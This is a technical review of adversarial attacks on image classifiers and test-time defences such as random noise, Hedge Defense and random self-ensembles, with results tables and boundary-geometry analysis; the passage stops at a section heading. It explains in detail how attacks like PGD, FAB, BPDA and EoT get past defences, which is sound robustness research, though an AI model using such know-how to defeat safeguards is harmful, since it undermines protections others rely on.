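# Perturbing adversarial examples as a defence: random noise and crafted counter-perturbations

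## Background: attacks, adversarially trained models and changes made at test time

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image recognition, the change is usually too small for a person to notice, but it can make a model classify a picture of a cat as a dog. Biggio and colleagues (2013) and Szegedy and colleagues (2014) described this effect. The most dependable remedy since then has been adversarial training, in which adversarial examples are generated during training and the model is trained to classify them correctly. Models trained this way still misclassify many attacked images, so some researchers have added a defence at test time, when the finished model receives an image to classify. The defender makes a second small change to the image before the model classifies it, to try to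 undo the effect of the attacker's change. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) is the central proposal of this kind.

### How an attack works

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image x and computes one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, giving class c the probability f_c(x) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_i), where the sum runs over all classes. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the model predicts the first class. The cross-entropy loss, −log f_y(x), measures how badly this output fits the true label y. In the example, it is 0.42 if the first class is the true one and 1.42 if the second is. Because the probabilities add up to one, any change to the image that lowers the loss for one class raises it for at least one other.

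Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the basic attack is

x_adv = argmax L(f(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε_a.

Here L is the loss and ε_a is the attack radius, the largest change the attacker may make. The attacker knows the true label y and uses it in the calculation.

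The size of a change depends on the norm ‖·‖ used to measure it. Most of the experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The usual L-infinity radius is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every value up or down by as much as 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and its usual radius is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This limit is much tighter, since changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. A change with an L2 length of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by only about 2.3/255.

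No formula gives the exact maximum for a deep network, so attackers approach it in steps. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. One step is

x_new = Π[ x_old + η · sign(∇L(f(x_old), y)) ].

The attacker computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the 3,072 values. The sign function keeps only the direction in which the loss rises, and the attacker moves every value by the full step size η, because moving some values less than others gains nothing under an L-infinity limit. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. Suppose a value is 120 in the original image and has reached 127 after earlier steps. A step of 4 would take it to 131, but the limit of 8 allows at most 128, so the projection sets it to 128. Wu and colleagues run 20 such steps with η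 = 4/255. PGD needs white-box access, meaning access to the weights and therefore to gradients. It continues after the model first errs, and the remaining steps keep raising the loss and often carry the image further past the decision boundary, the surface on which the model's answer changes.

Six other attacks recur in papers on test-time defences. They differ in how much access to the model the attacker needs and in how far they push an input past the decision boundary.

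- **Carlini-Wagner (C&W)** replaces the cross-entropy by the gap between the largest wrong logit and the logit of the true class. In the version that Wu and colleagues test, the attacker maximises this gap within the attack radius. It requires gradients and, like PGD, continues after the first success.
- **DeepFool** treats the decision boundary as locally flat and steps toward its nearest part. It requires gradients, and it stops as soon as the predicted class changes, which leaves the image just across the boundary.
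- **FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) refines DeepFool. It looks for the smallest change that produces any wrong answer. It also requires gradients, and after a first success it spends its remaining steps on making the change smaller, so that its results too lie close to the boundary.
- **APGD and AutoAttack.** APGD is a variant of PGD that sets its own step size and runs through its full number of steps, with white-box access. AutoAttack is the field's standard test and combines four attacks: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD aimed at particular wrong classes, FAB and Square. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail, and once one of them succeeds the others skip that image. AutoAttack does not then go on to raise the model's confidence in the wrong answer, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time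 Defenses*.
- **Square** is a query attack: the attacker sees only the scores that the model returns. It alters square patches of the image at random and keeps an alteration if the scores move the right way. It tends to stop at the first success, to save queries.
- **RayS** works with even less, since the attacker sees only the predicted label. It searches for a direction in which the boundary is near. It too tends to stop once it has a successful example within the radius.

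The stopping rules look like a technicality, but they largely explain why small random noise undoes some of these attacks and hardly touches others.

### Adversarial training and the gap it leaves

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective. For a model with weights θ, the goal is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_a of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

with the average taken over the training images. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice the trainer approximates the maximum with a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked images.

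Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. Robust accuracy always depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues tested a well-known model trained with a method called TRADES and measured a robust accuracy of 59.45% against Square, 55.83% against PGD, 54.47% against C&W and 53.09% against AutoAttack. A weak attack can miss changes that would fool the model, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst permitted change. Much of the dispute over test-time defences is about how close the tests came to that worst case.

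The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has established for them, usually with AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 figures below are from the leaderboard as it stood on 2 April 2026. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet figures come from the project's own description as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, which lists the repository's last update as 31 March 2025.

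| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD adversarial training (Madry and colleagues, 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | First place: Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Standard training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
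| ImageNet, 4/255 | First place: MIMIR, with a Swin-L transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. An attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers the top model's accuracy by 20 points. The average gap is larger. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for this radius and found 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. He also estimated that the robust models' clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of conventionally trained models with the same or a closely related architecture.

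Bunzel names a different CIFAR-10 leader, MeanSparse, because he ranks by the raw AutoAttack score. MeanSparse adds an operator to the trained Bartoldson model, and the result scores 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, a point and a half above the original. RobustBench records that an attack adapted to the operator lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original, so the apparent gain came from AutoAttack's poor fit to the new component.

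### What the defender may do

At test time the defender receives an image x′ without knowing whether it is an ordinary image or an adversarial example. The defender also does not know the true label, which is the main disadvantage compared with the attacker, who used the label to build the attack. The defender may replace x′ with some x″ such that ‖x″ − x′‖ ≤ ε_d, where ε_d is the defence radius, and the model then classifies x″. The simplest replacement is x′ plus random noise. A counter-perturbation is a change computed for the particular image, typically with the same kind of gradient steps that the attacker uses.

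Wu and colleagues set ε_d equal to ε_a by default. The defender can then always reach the original image, because the attacker moved it by at most ε_a. But the defender cannot recognise the original, and a step in the wrong direction can leave the image as far as 16/255 from it. Any such defence will therefore correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones, and it is worth having only if the corrections outnumber the losses without much harm to clean accuracy. Some defenders add a gate, a test that decides whether an incoming image receives a counter-perturbation.

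Croce and colleagues call this family input purification and distinguish it from model adaptation, in which the defender leaves the image unchanged and adjusts the model's weights or internal activations for each input. The baseline for both is the static model, which is the classifier with nothing added at test time. Computing a change for every image slows inference. The nine defences Croce and colleagues examined took between 2 and 518 times as long per image as the static model.

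### Three kinds of attacker

A defence-unaware attacker computes adversarial examples on the static model and then submits them to the defended one. Wu and colleagues' main results use this kind of attack. They kept the defence out of the attack stage because, they argued, attacks run on the defended model are much weaker and would make the defence look more effective than it is.

A defence-aware attacker knows how the defender will change the image and looks for adversarial examples that survive the change. This is also called an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues assume that such an attacker has full access to the classifier and any auxiliary network, but not to the state of the random number generator. Two standard tools help the attacker compute useful gradients. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces a step of the defence that is hard to differentiate with a simple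 stand-in when computing gradients. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) handles randomness by averaging the gradients over many random draws of the defence.

The third attacker can only query the system and see what it returns. When the system is deployed, its replies already include the effect of the defence, whether or not the attacker knows about it. A laboratory test can easily miss this effect. Wu and colleagues ran Square and RayS against the static model and applied the defence only to the finished examples, so their results for query attacks do not apply to an attacker who queries the defended system.

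### The claim of Wu et al. and the dispute over it

Wu and colleagues tested 25 robust models under nine attacks and reported that adding small random noise to adversarial examples restores some correct predictions on adversarially trained models, and that a computed counter-perturbation restores more. Their method, Hedge Defense, perturbs the input to increase the sum of the losses for all classes. They reasoned that adversarial training has made the output for the true class less sensitive to small changes than the outputs for the wrong classes. On the strongest CIFAR-10 model they tested, the method raised robust accuracy from 66.16% to 72.66% against AutoAttack and from 71.76% to 83.30% against Square. On ImageNet, it raised one model's robust accuracy from 33.18% to 38.54% against 100-step PGD. They also tried several defence-aware attacks and reported that the defence remained effective.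 Croce and colleagues later tested it with stronger defence-aware attacks, combining APGD with BPDA and EoT and with adversarial examples transferred from the static model, which is the classifier without the defence. The published robust accuracy for the classifier they used was 65.70%, but they measured 61.0%, which is below the static model's 63.0%. They attributed the reported gains to testing with attacks not designed for the defence, as with MeanSparse. The RobustBench leaderboard cannot be used to resolve the disagreement, because it excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation at test time, and Hedge Defense does both.

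## Why small random noise undoes some adversarial examples and not others

Wu and colleagues added random noise to adversarial examples. For some attacks, this restored the right answer on about half of the images that had fooled the model, but for others it restored almost none. The difference has two explanations, one based on how far past the decision boundary each attack leaves an image and the other on how adversarial training changes the model's outputs for the true class and the wrong classes.

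### The measurement

On CIFAR-10, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run an attack on the static model for the 10,000 test images, with an attack radius of 8/255, and record which images the model now misclassifies.
2. Add an independent random amount to each of the 3,072 values of every attacked image, drawn uniformly between −8/255 and +8/255.
3. Classify the noisy images with the same model.
4. Count the answers that turn from false to true and the answers that turn from true to false. The difference is the net gain.

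Some answers also change from one wrong class to another. These changes do not affect accuracy, but Wu and colleagues count them separately because an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer has then partly failed.

They tested 25 robust models under nine attacks. Of these models, 24 came from RobustBench, and they trained the other one themselves. They repeated each evaluation three times for eight of the robust models and report that results mostly varied by around 0.1% between repeats.

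The table gives the results for the TRADES model, whose clean accuracy is 84.92%. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper. It is the gain in robust accuracy divided by the share of images that the attack had fooled, or (after − before) / (clean − before).

| Attack | Robust accuracy before noise | Robust accuracy after noise | Net share of fooled images recovered |
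|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 53.56% | 69.33% | 50% |
| RayS | 59.69% | 71.29% | 46% |
| Square | 59.45% | 67.79% | 33% |
| DeepFool | 58.15% | 65.48% | 27% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 54.47% | 58.65% | 14% |
| AutoAttack | 53.09% | 54.51% | 4% |
| APGD, aimed at particular wrong classes | 53.09% | 54.22% | 4% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 55.08% | 56.06% | 3% |
| PGD | 55.83% | 56.03% | under 1% |
| Worst case over all nine | 53.06% | 53.02% | none |

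The noise changes the ranking of the attacks. Without it, FAB is the stronger attack, leaving the model about two points less accurate than PGD does. With it, the model is 13 points more accurate against FAB than against PGD. The same noise costs very little on unattacked images, where accuracy falls from 84.92% to 84.69%, a net loss of 23 images in 10,000. Images from FAB, RayS and Square are therefore much easier to disturb than ordinary ones. (For CLIP, a model that relates images to text, researchers have found the opposite under weak noise, as a later section describes.)

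The last row of the table, worst-case accuracy, matters most for a defender. An image counts as correct in that row only if the model classifies it correctly under all nine attacks, and noise does not improve the figure. Noise helps against an attacker who uses only FAB or Square, but not against one who can try several attacks and submit whichever result works. The test is somewhat harsh on noise, because each image faces nine separate random draws and one bad draw is enough for it to count as misclassified. But the attackers in this test did not know about the noise, and an attacker who did could only do better.

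The pattern holds across most of the other models. On the 24 models from RobustBench, noise recovers between about 45% and 60% of the images fooled by FAB and less than 2% of those fooled by PGD. (Two of the 24 rows have identical figures under different model names, so there may be only 23 separate results.) The worst-case accuracy changes by less than half a percentage point on 23 of the 25 models. The largest change is a rise from 38.81% to 40.55% on the model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves.

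They also tested three models against attacks limited to an L2 norm of 0.5. By the same calculation, noise recovered 47% to 52% of the images fooled by FAB and 1% to 4% of those fooled by APGD with the cross-entropy loss. The difference between the attacks therefore does not depend on the L-infinity limit.

The model they trained themselves is an exception. FAB left its accuracy at 72.68%, against 46.97% for PGD, so FAB evidently worked poorly on it. Noise recovered almost none of the few images that FAB had made the model misclassify. RayS lowered the accuracy to 60.93%, and noise raised it to 82.94%, a recovery of 99%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, two of the four robust models follow the usual pattern and the other two show the same odd results for FAB and RayS. Neither of the explanations below accounts for these three cases.

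### How far past the boundary each attack goes

When a flat decision boundary separates the true class from a wrong class, an adversarial example lies on the wrong side, at some L2 distance r from the boundary. Noise can bring it back only if the noise's component straight towards the boundary is larger than r. Components parallel to the boundary don't change the distance.

Random noise moves an image very little in any one direction. Suppose each of the 3,072 components of the noise is independent and has standard deviation σ. The total length of the noise is then about σ√3072, or 55σ. The movement along any single fixed direction has a standard deviation of only σ, however many dimensions there are. If that direction involves many pixels, the movement is also close to normally distributed, because it is a weighted sum of many independent amounts. The chance that the noise returns the image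 to the true class is therefore

P(return) = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and +8/255 has a standard deviation of (8/255)/√3, or about 0.018 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Its total length is about 1.0. Putting σ = 0.018 into the formula gives these chances of return:

| Distance r past the boundary | Chance that noise returns the image |
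|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 29% |
| 0.02 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% |

An L-infinity attack with a radius of 8/255 can reach an L2 length of 1.74. Only the part of the attack that goes beyond the boundary counts towards r, but a small distance is enough to make return unlikely. Suppose the attacker moves every value by one further brightness step of 1/255, which is a quarter the size of each of PGD's 20 steps. This extra move has an L2 length of 0.22. If only a quarter of that length points directly away from the boundary, r is still 0.054 and the chance of return is about 0.1%.

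Recovery differs between the attacks because their stopping rules differ. FAB minimises the size of its change, so its results should lie at r close to 0, where the formula gives a recovery of 50%. The measured value on the TRADES model is also 50%. RayS is close, at 46%. Recovery is 33% for Square, whose first success may already lie some way past the boundary because the attack alters a whole patch at once. DeepFool's steps assume a flat boundary and can overshoot a real one.

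Wu and colleagues give essentially this explanation and add a practical reason for the query attacks. Square and RayS typically need between 1,000 and 40,000 queries for a single image, and a run over the whole test set takes 20 to 30 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping at the first success saves much of this time, but the image was still harmless one step earlier. To resist noise, a query attacker would have to find a small region in which nearly every image is misclassified, which is harder without gradients. They also note that Square could keep querying after its first success and that FAB could aim for a point some distance past the boundary. These adversarial examples are therefore easy to undo because of how people have set up the attacks, and an attacker can change the set-up.

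The net recovery of under 1% for PGD is compatible with a sizeable group of PGD images near the boundary. PGD pushes every image towards the boundary, including the images on which it fails. After the attack, some images lie just past the boundary and others just short of it, and noise moves images across in both directions. If the two groups are about the same size, the net gain is close to zero even when the noise changes many individual answers. With FAB, the fooled images cluster just past the boundary and there is no similar cluster on the other side, so nearly all the changes are corrections.

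The Carlini-Wagner attack fits less well. Like PGD, it continues after the first success, so it should leave images about equally far past the boundary. Yet noise recovers 14% of its images on the TRADES model. The formula gives r of about 0.02 for this rate if all the images were equally far past the boundary. Wu and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which the attack gains strength but its examples become less stable under later changes. They did not measure the distance r for this or any other attack, so the evidence for the first explanation is indirect, consisting of the stopping rules and the agreement between the formula and the recovery rates.

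### Are real decision boundaries flat enough for the formula?

A deep network does not have flat boundaries, so the formula is only as accurate as the flat-boundary approximation. Several groups have tested this approximation by asking how much noise would make a model misclassify an ordinary image. The geometry is the same, except that the image starts on the correct side of the boundary rather than the wrong side.

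Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest change that alters a model's answer with the smallest change that does so in a randomly chosen direction. They proved that, for a classifier with flat boundaries in d dimensions, the change in a random direction must be about √d times as long, with high probability. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, which matches the calculation above, where noise of length 1.0 moves an image about 1/55 of that length towards the boundary.

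The result also holds for curved boundaries, provided that the curvature is small. Curvature here is defined by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. The more sharply the boundary bends, the smaller this ball is and the higher the curvature. A flat boundary admits balls of any size, so its curvature is zero.

The theorem also covers changes that are mostly random. If someone picks m random directions and searches for the most effective change that uses only those directions, the required length is about √(d/m) times the minimum. When m is 1% of the dimensions, a change 10 times the minimum is enough. On CIFAR-10, searching over about 31 random directions therefore reduces the factor from 55 to 10. This helps to explain why a defender can gain so much by computing a change instead of drawing it at random.

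To check the theorem, Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 random images each and reported the ratio of the measured length to the predicted one. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.01 when m was a quarter of the dimensions and 1.10 when m was 1% of them. For VGG-19, a larger network for ImageNet, it was 1.04 at 1%. The agreement is close, but these measurements do not go below 1% of the dimensions, so they leave out pure noise, which is a single random direction. The theorem's condition on the curvature is strictest and its bounds are widest in that case.

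Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested pure noise directly. For a flat boundary they write

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where μ is the share of noisy versions of an image that the model misclassifies and d is the distance from the image to the nearest error. This is the return formula solved for the distance. In their example, a linear model misclassifies 1% of noisy images at σ = 0.1. It must then have an error only 0.23 away from the original image, while the noisy images themselves lie about 5.54 away in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy image.

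They then tested real networks, including an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the flat model predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, the flat model predicted an error of a particular class at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. For the same image, an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024. The flat model gives a reasonable estimate of the distance to the boundary with one given class, but several boundaries can run close to the same image.

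Wu and colleagues used uniform noise and Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise, but this makes little difference. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √d scaling for both kinds, for linear classifiers and for classifiers whose boundary is approximately flat near the image.

The geometry also explains why random noise does so little to the classification of ordinary images. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), the boundary is far from a typical image in most random cross-sections of the input space, and it takes noise with a very large variance to fool most networks in practical use. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, found that the sensitive directions are few and shared across images. They collected the 200 directions in which the boundary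 of a small CIFAR-10 network curved most. The component of adversarial changes in these directions had 64% of their total L2 length, against 25% for random noise. The network also tolerated far more noise when it avoided the 200 directions than when it was confined to them.

### Why noise recovers more than half on a conventionally trained model

If the boundary is flat, noise can return at most half of the images to the correct class, because even at r = 0 it is as likely to push an image deeper into the wrong class as to bring it back. Recovery from FAB is close to this limit on adversarially trained models but far above it on the conventionally trained model in the same study.

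That model has a clean accuracy of 94.78%. FAB lowers it to 0.04% and noise raises it to 84.37%, a recovery of 89% by the arithmetic used for the TRADES model. The recovery is 84% for RayS, 78% for DeepFool and 59% for Square. For PGD, accuracy is 0.00% both before and after noise.

Noise can restore the true class more than half the time if the boundary curves so that the wrong class occupies a bulge or a thin strip surrounded by the true class. Noise moves the image mainly sideways, along the boundary, which has no effect if the boundary is flat but takes the image out of the wrong class if it lies on the surface of a bulge.

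The curvature needed is small. Suppose the wrong class fills a ball of radius R and the adversarial example lies on its surface. Moving sideways by a length L leaves the image about L²/(2R) outside the ball, so the chance of return is roughly Φ(L²/(2Rσ)). With L = 1.0 and σ = 0.018, a chance of 89% requires R to be about 23. A ball with a radius 23 times the length of the noise looks almost flat in any two-dimensional picture, but the noise moves the image along more than 3,000 sideways directions at once, and their small contributions add up to a large effect. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every FAB image lies exactly on the boundary and that the curvature is the same in all directions.

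If this account is right, adversarial training should make boundaries flatter. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, some conventionally and some adversarially. Starting from a correctly classified test image, they searched for the nearest point of the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. At these points, they computed how strongly the boundary bends in each direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the image and made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. This is consistent with the recovery rates of 45% to 60% on adversarially trained models and 89% on the conventional one.

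The direction in which boundaries bend is less certain. Paiton and colleagues find that the average curvature of conventionally trained networks tends to be more negative, which in their convention means that the boundary bows outward, away from the image. The wrong class then forms the bulge, which is the shape needed to explain the noise results. The 2017 study by Fawzi and colleagues also found a negative average near ordinary images, but a positive one near slightly perturbed images, and used the change of sign to detect adversarial examples and recover the original label. However, their formula, read literally, gives a negative value when the boundary bends around the ordinary image, which is the opposite shape, so the two studies agree on the sign but may not agree on what it means. The 89% recovery is therefore useful as separate evidence, because neither a flat boundary nor one that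 bends around the ordinary image could produce it.

The regions that the conventional model misclassifies cannot be thin everywhere, though, because noise returns none of PGD's adversarial examples to the correct class. The bulges and strips occur close to the original image, where FAB and RayS stop.

### The second explanation: a steadier output for the true class

Wu and colleagues also propose a cause that lies in the model and not in the attack. It uses the local Lipschitz constant, which is a bound on how fast an output can change near a given input. For an output g, it is the smallest number K such that

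|g(a) − g(b)| ≤ K · ‖a − b‖

for all inputs a and b in the neighbourhood. A small K means that the output is steady, and a large K means that a slight change to the image can change the output a lot.

Adversarial training lowers the loss for the true class on attacked images, so it should make the output for that class steady throughout the neighbourhood of each training image. It does nothing comparable for any particular wrong class. An adversarial example usually lies within the same neighbourhood. According to Wu and colleagues, the output for the wrong class, though highest, therefore changes steeply around that point, while the output for the true class stays steady. A second change to the image should then weaken the output for the wrong class more than the output for the true class.

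This explanation overlaps with the first. Let m be the gap between the logit of the wrong class and the logit of the true class at the adversarial example, and let G be the rate at which this gap changes in its steepest direction. The distance to the boundary is then approximately

r ≈ m / G.

If the gap is 0.5 and G is 10, the image is 0.05 past the boundary, and noise returns it across the boundary 0.3% of the time. If G is 25 instead, the distance falls to 0.02 and the chance rises to 13%. The same lead in logits is therefore easier to undo when the output for the wrong class is steeper.

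Random noise has no preferred direction, so it raises a steep output as often as it lowers it, and steepness alone does not favour the true class. Only the slope of the gap between the two classes' outputs matters, whichever class contributes it. Which class is steeper becomes important when the defender chooses the direction of the change, because a change that lowers all the outputs at once will lower the steep ones most.

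The direct evidence comes from one measurement on the TRADES model. Wu and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constants of the wrong class and the true class for adversarial examples that Hedge Defense had corrected. The wrong class's constant was generally larger. In the smaller number of images that the defence had changed from correctly to incorrectly classified, the true class's constant was generally larger.

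The measurement supports the claim that Hedge Defense works when the true class is steadier and does harm when it is not. It is weaker evidence that adversarial training makes the true class steadier in general, because the authors selected images by whether the defence had changed the answer. They give no figures for fooled images that stayed wrong or correctly classified images that stayed right. The true-to-false cases also show that the true class is sometimes less steady, even on an adversarially trained model.

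A second experiment tested how easily an attacker can change a model's answer. The TRADES model classifies 8,492 of the 10,000 test images correctly. PGD fooled it on 2,908 of these and failed on the other 5,584. Wu and colleagues then attacked whatever answer the model now gave, right or wrong. Their attack changed 2,889 of the 2,908 wrong answers but only 2,551 of the 5,584 right ones. It returned 66% of the wrong answers (1,928) to the correct class.

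The paper interprets this as evidence that adversarial training protects the true class but leaves the wrong ones exposed. Part of the difference would arise without any such protection. For every fooled image, some change must restore the right answer, since the original image is within the allowed distance. The 5,584 other images had just withstood the same kind of attack, so they had already been selected for being harder to change. The procedure would also be a poor defence. Attacking the model's answer on all 8,492 images would spoil more right answers than it restored, reducing the number of correct answers from 5,584 to 4,961.

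However, Walter and colleagues (2025) found adversarial examples in regions where the loss is flat and the model is confident of the wrong answer, which they call the "Uncanny Valley", as summarised in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025). The output for the wrong class is not steep there, so a small change to the input would have little effect on it. Wu and colleagues assume instead that attacks usually produce low-confidence answers. Both can be true of different attacks or models. An attack that continues long after its first success is more likely to reach a flat, confident region, which would also be expected of PGD under the first explanation.

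### Which explanation fits the noise results

If an adversarial example's distance past the decision boundary determines whether noise undoes it, recovery should depend mainly on the attack. Attacks that stop at the boundary should lose about half of their successes on a model with flat boundaries and more on a model with curved ones, whether or not the model has had adversarial training. Attacks that continue past the boundary should lose very few. Most measurements fit these predictions, including those with L2 attacks and those on the conventionally trained model. However, the stopping rule does not explain the 14% recovery from Carlini-Wagner, and the odd behaviour of FAB and RayS on three models remains unexplained.

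Noise reverses more FAB examples on the conventional model than on the adversarially trained TRADES model, with recovery of 89% and 50% respectively. If the steadiness of the true class were the main cause, noise should work best on adversarially trained models. Steadiness would also make differences between attacks on the same model hard to explain, because FAB and PGD act on the same trained outputs. Wu and colleagues present the vulnerability to noise as a property of adversarial examples on adversarially trained models, but their table shows a stronger effect without adversarial training.

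The second explanation explains the results of counter-perturbations better than those of noise. On the TRADES model, Hedge Defense recovers more images than noise does against every attack, while on the conventional model the two perform almost the same. This would be expected if a directed change works by exploiting the steadier output that adversarial training gives to the true class. A directed change also matters most for the images that noise cannot help, and after PGD on the TRADES model, noise corrects a net of only 20 images out of 10,000.

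## Using random noise as the whole defence: distribution, strength and voting

Small uniform noise alone gives almost no protection against PGD. A defender can try to improve on this with stronger noise, a vote over several noisy copies of the input, noise inside the network, or training on noise. These choices affect one another. Strong noise requires a model trained for it, and a vote can either increase or remove the benefit of noise.

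### How much noise a classifier tolerates

Cao and Gong (2017) proposed an early defence of this kind in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. Their method draws random points uniformly from a small cube centred on the input image, classifies each point with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. They chose the largest cube that did not lower accuracy on unattacked validation images. The method requires no retraining, but a network not trained on noise soon starts to make mistakes as the cube grows, so this rule keeps the noise weak.

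Adversarially trained models tolerate more noise than conventionally trained ones. In the main CIFAR-10 results of Wu and colleagues, uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value lowers the clean accuracy of the eight adversarially trained models by 0.18 to 0.42 percentage points, and that of the conventionally trained model by 3.46 points, from 94.78% to 91.32%.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, added Gaussian noise both to the image and inside the network. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the image noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is 11 times that of the uniform noise above (0.018). The noise before each later convolution layer has a standard deviation of 0.1. The method then averages the class probabilities over several runs. When they added noise to a conventionally trained network only at test time, its accuracy on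 unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell to about 20%.

They therefore trained the network with fresh noise at every step, minimising the average loss over random draws. This also helps the averaged prediction, because

−log(average of p) ≤ average of (−log p),

where p is the probability of the true class on one draw. If p is 0.9 on one draw and 0.3 on another, the average loss is 0.65, but the loss of the averaged prediction is only 0.51. Training on single noisy predictions therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the average.

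Noise during training also changes the shape of the loss. For small σ, the average loss over the noise is approximately

L + (σ²/2) · Tr(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise and Tr is the sum of its diagonal. Training on noise thus penalises a loss that curves upwards around the training images. Liu and colleagues go further and describe this as equivalent to limiting the network's Lipschitz constant. That step assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have, and the approximation itself is doubtful at σ = 0.2.

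They tested the method with a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to the randomness. The attacker minimises the size of the change to the image plus c times a term that is lower when the image is misclassified, so a larger c gives a stronger attack. The results for CIFAR-10 are as follows.

| Attack strength c | Accuracy without a defence | Accuracy with Random Self-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.38% | 90.00% |
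| 0.03 | 8.93% | 86.06% |
| 0.06 | 5.06% | 79.44% |
| 0.1 | 3.56% | 67.19% |
| 0.2 | 2.19% | 34.75% |

PGD adversarial training did slightly better than Random Self-Ensemble but took about ten times as long. Noise at test time helped, since a network trained with noise but tested without it did worse against the weaker attacks. But some of this benefit may not last against a better attacker. Liu and colleagues say that one purpose of the test-time noise is to disturb the gradients the attacker computes, and an attacker can reduce this disturbance with EoT.

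Uniform and Gaussian noise give similar results at the same standard deviation. Uniform noise keeps every value within a fixed defence radius. The main advantage of Gaussian noise is that it has no preferred direction, which makes it possible to prove a guarantee about the outcome of a vote.

### One draw or a vote

Wu and colleagues classified a single noisy copy of each image. With a flat boundary, taking the majority answer over many noisy copies works worse, because noise returns an adversarial example to the true class in fewer than half of the draws and the wrong class usually wins the vote. For an image 0.01 past the boundary, one draw of the small uniform noise gives the right answer 29% of the time. A majority vote over 11 draws is right about 7% of the time, and a vote over 101 draws is right less than once in 10,000 times. With enough draws, the vote gives the same answer as the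 static model.

A vote helps when noise restores the true class in more than half of the draws, which requires a curved boundary. The conventionally trained model probably meets this condition against FAB, because a single draw of noise corrected 89% of the images on which FAB had fooled it. Region-based classification was designed for conventionally trained networks. On adversarially trained models, where recovery from FAB is close to 50%, a vote should remove much of the gain that a single draw provides.

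The results for Random Self-Ensemble fit this account. Averaging over 50 draws was about 8 percentage points more accurate than a single draw when the attack was weak. Strong noise causes many mistakes on images that are still on the correct side of the boundary, and averaging removes most of these mistakes. Once the average L2 size of the attacker's change exceeded 0.93, a single draw did better. Liu and colleagues suggest that most noisy copies are then misclassified, so only an unusual draw can give the right answer. Accuracy on unattacked images improved little beyond about 10 draws.

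### Averaging features over shifted copies

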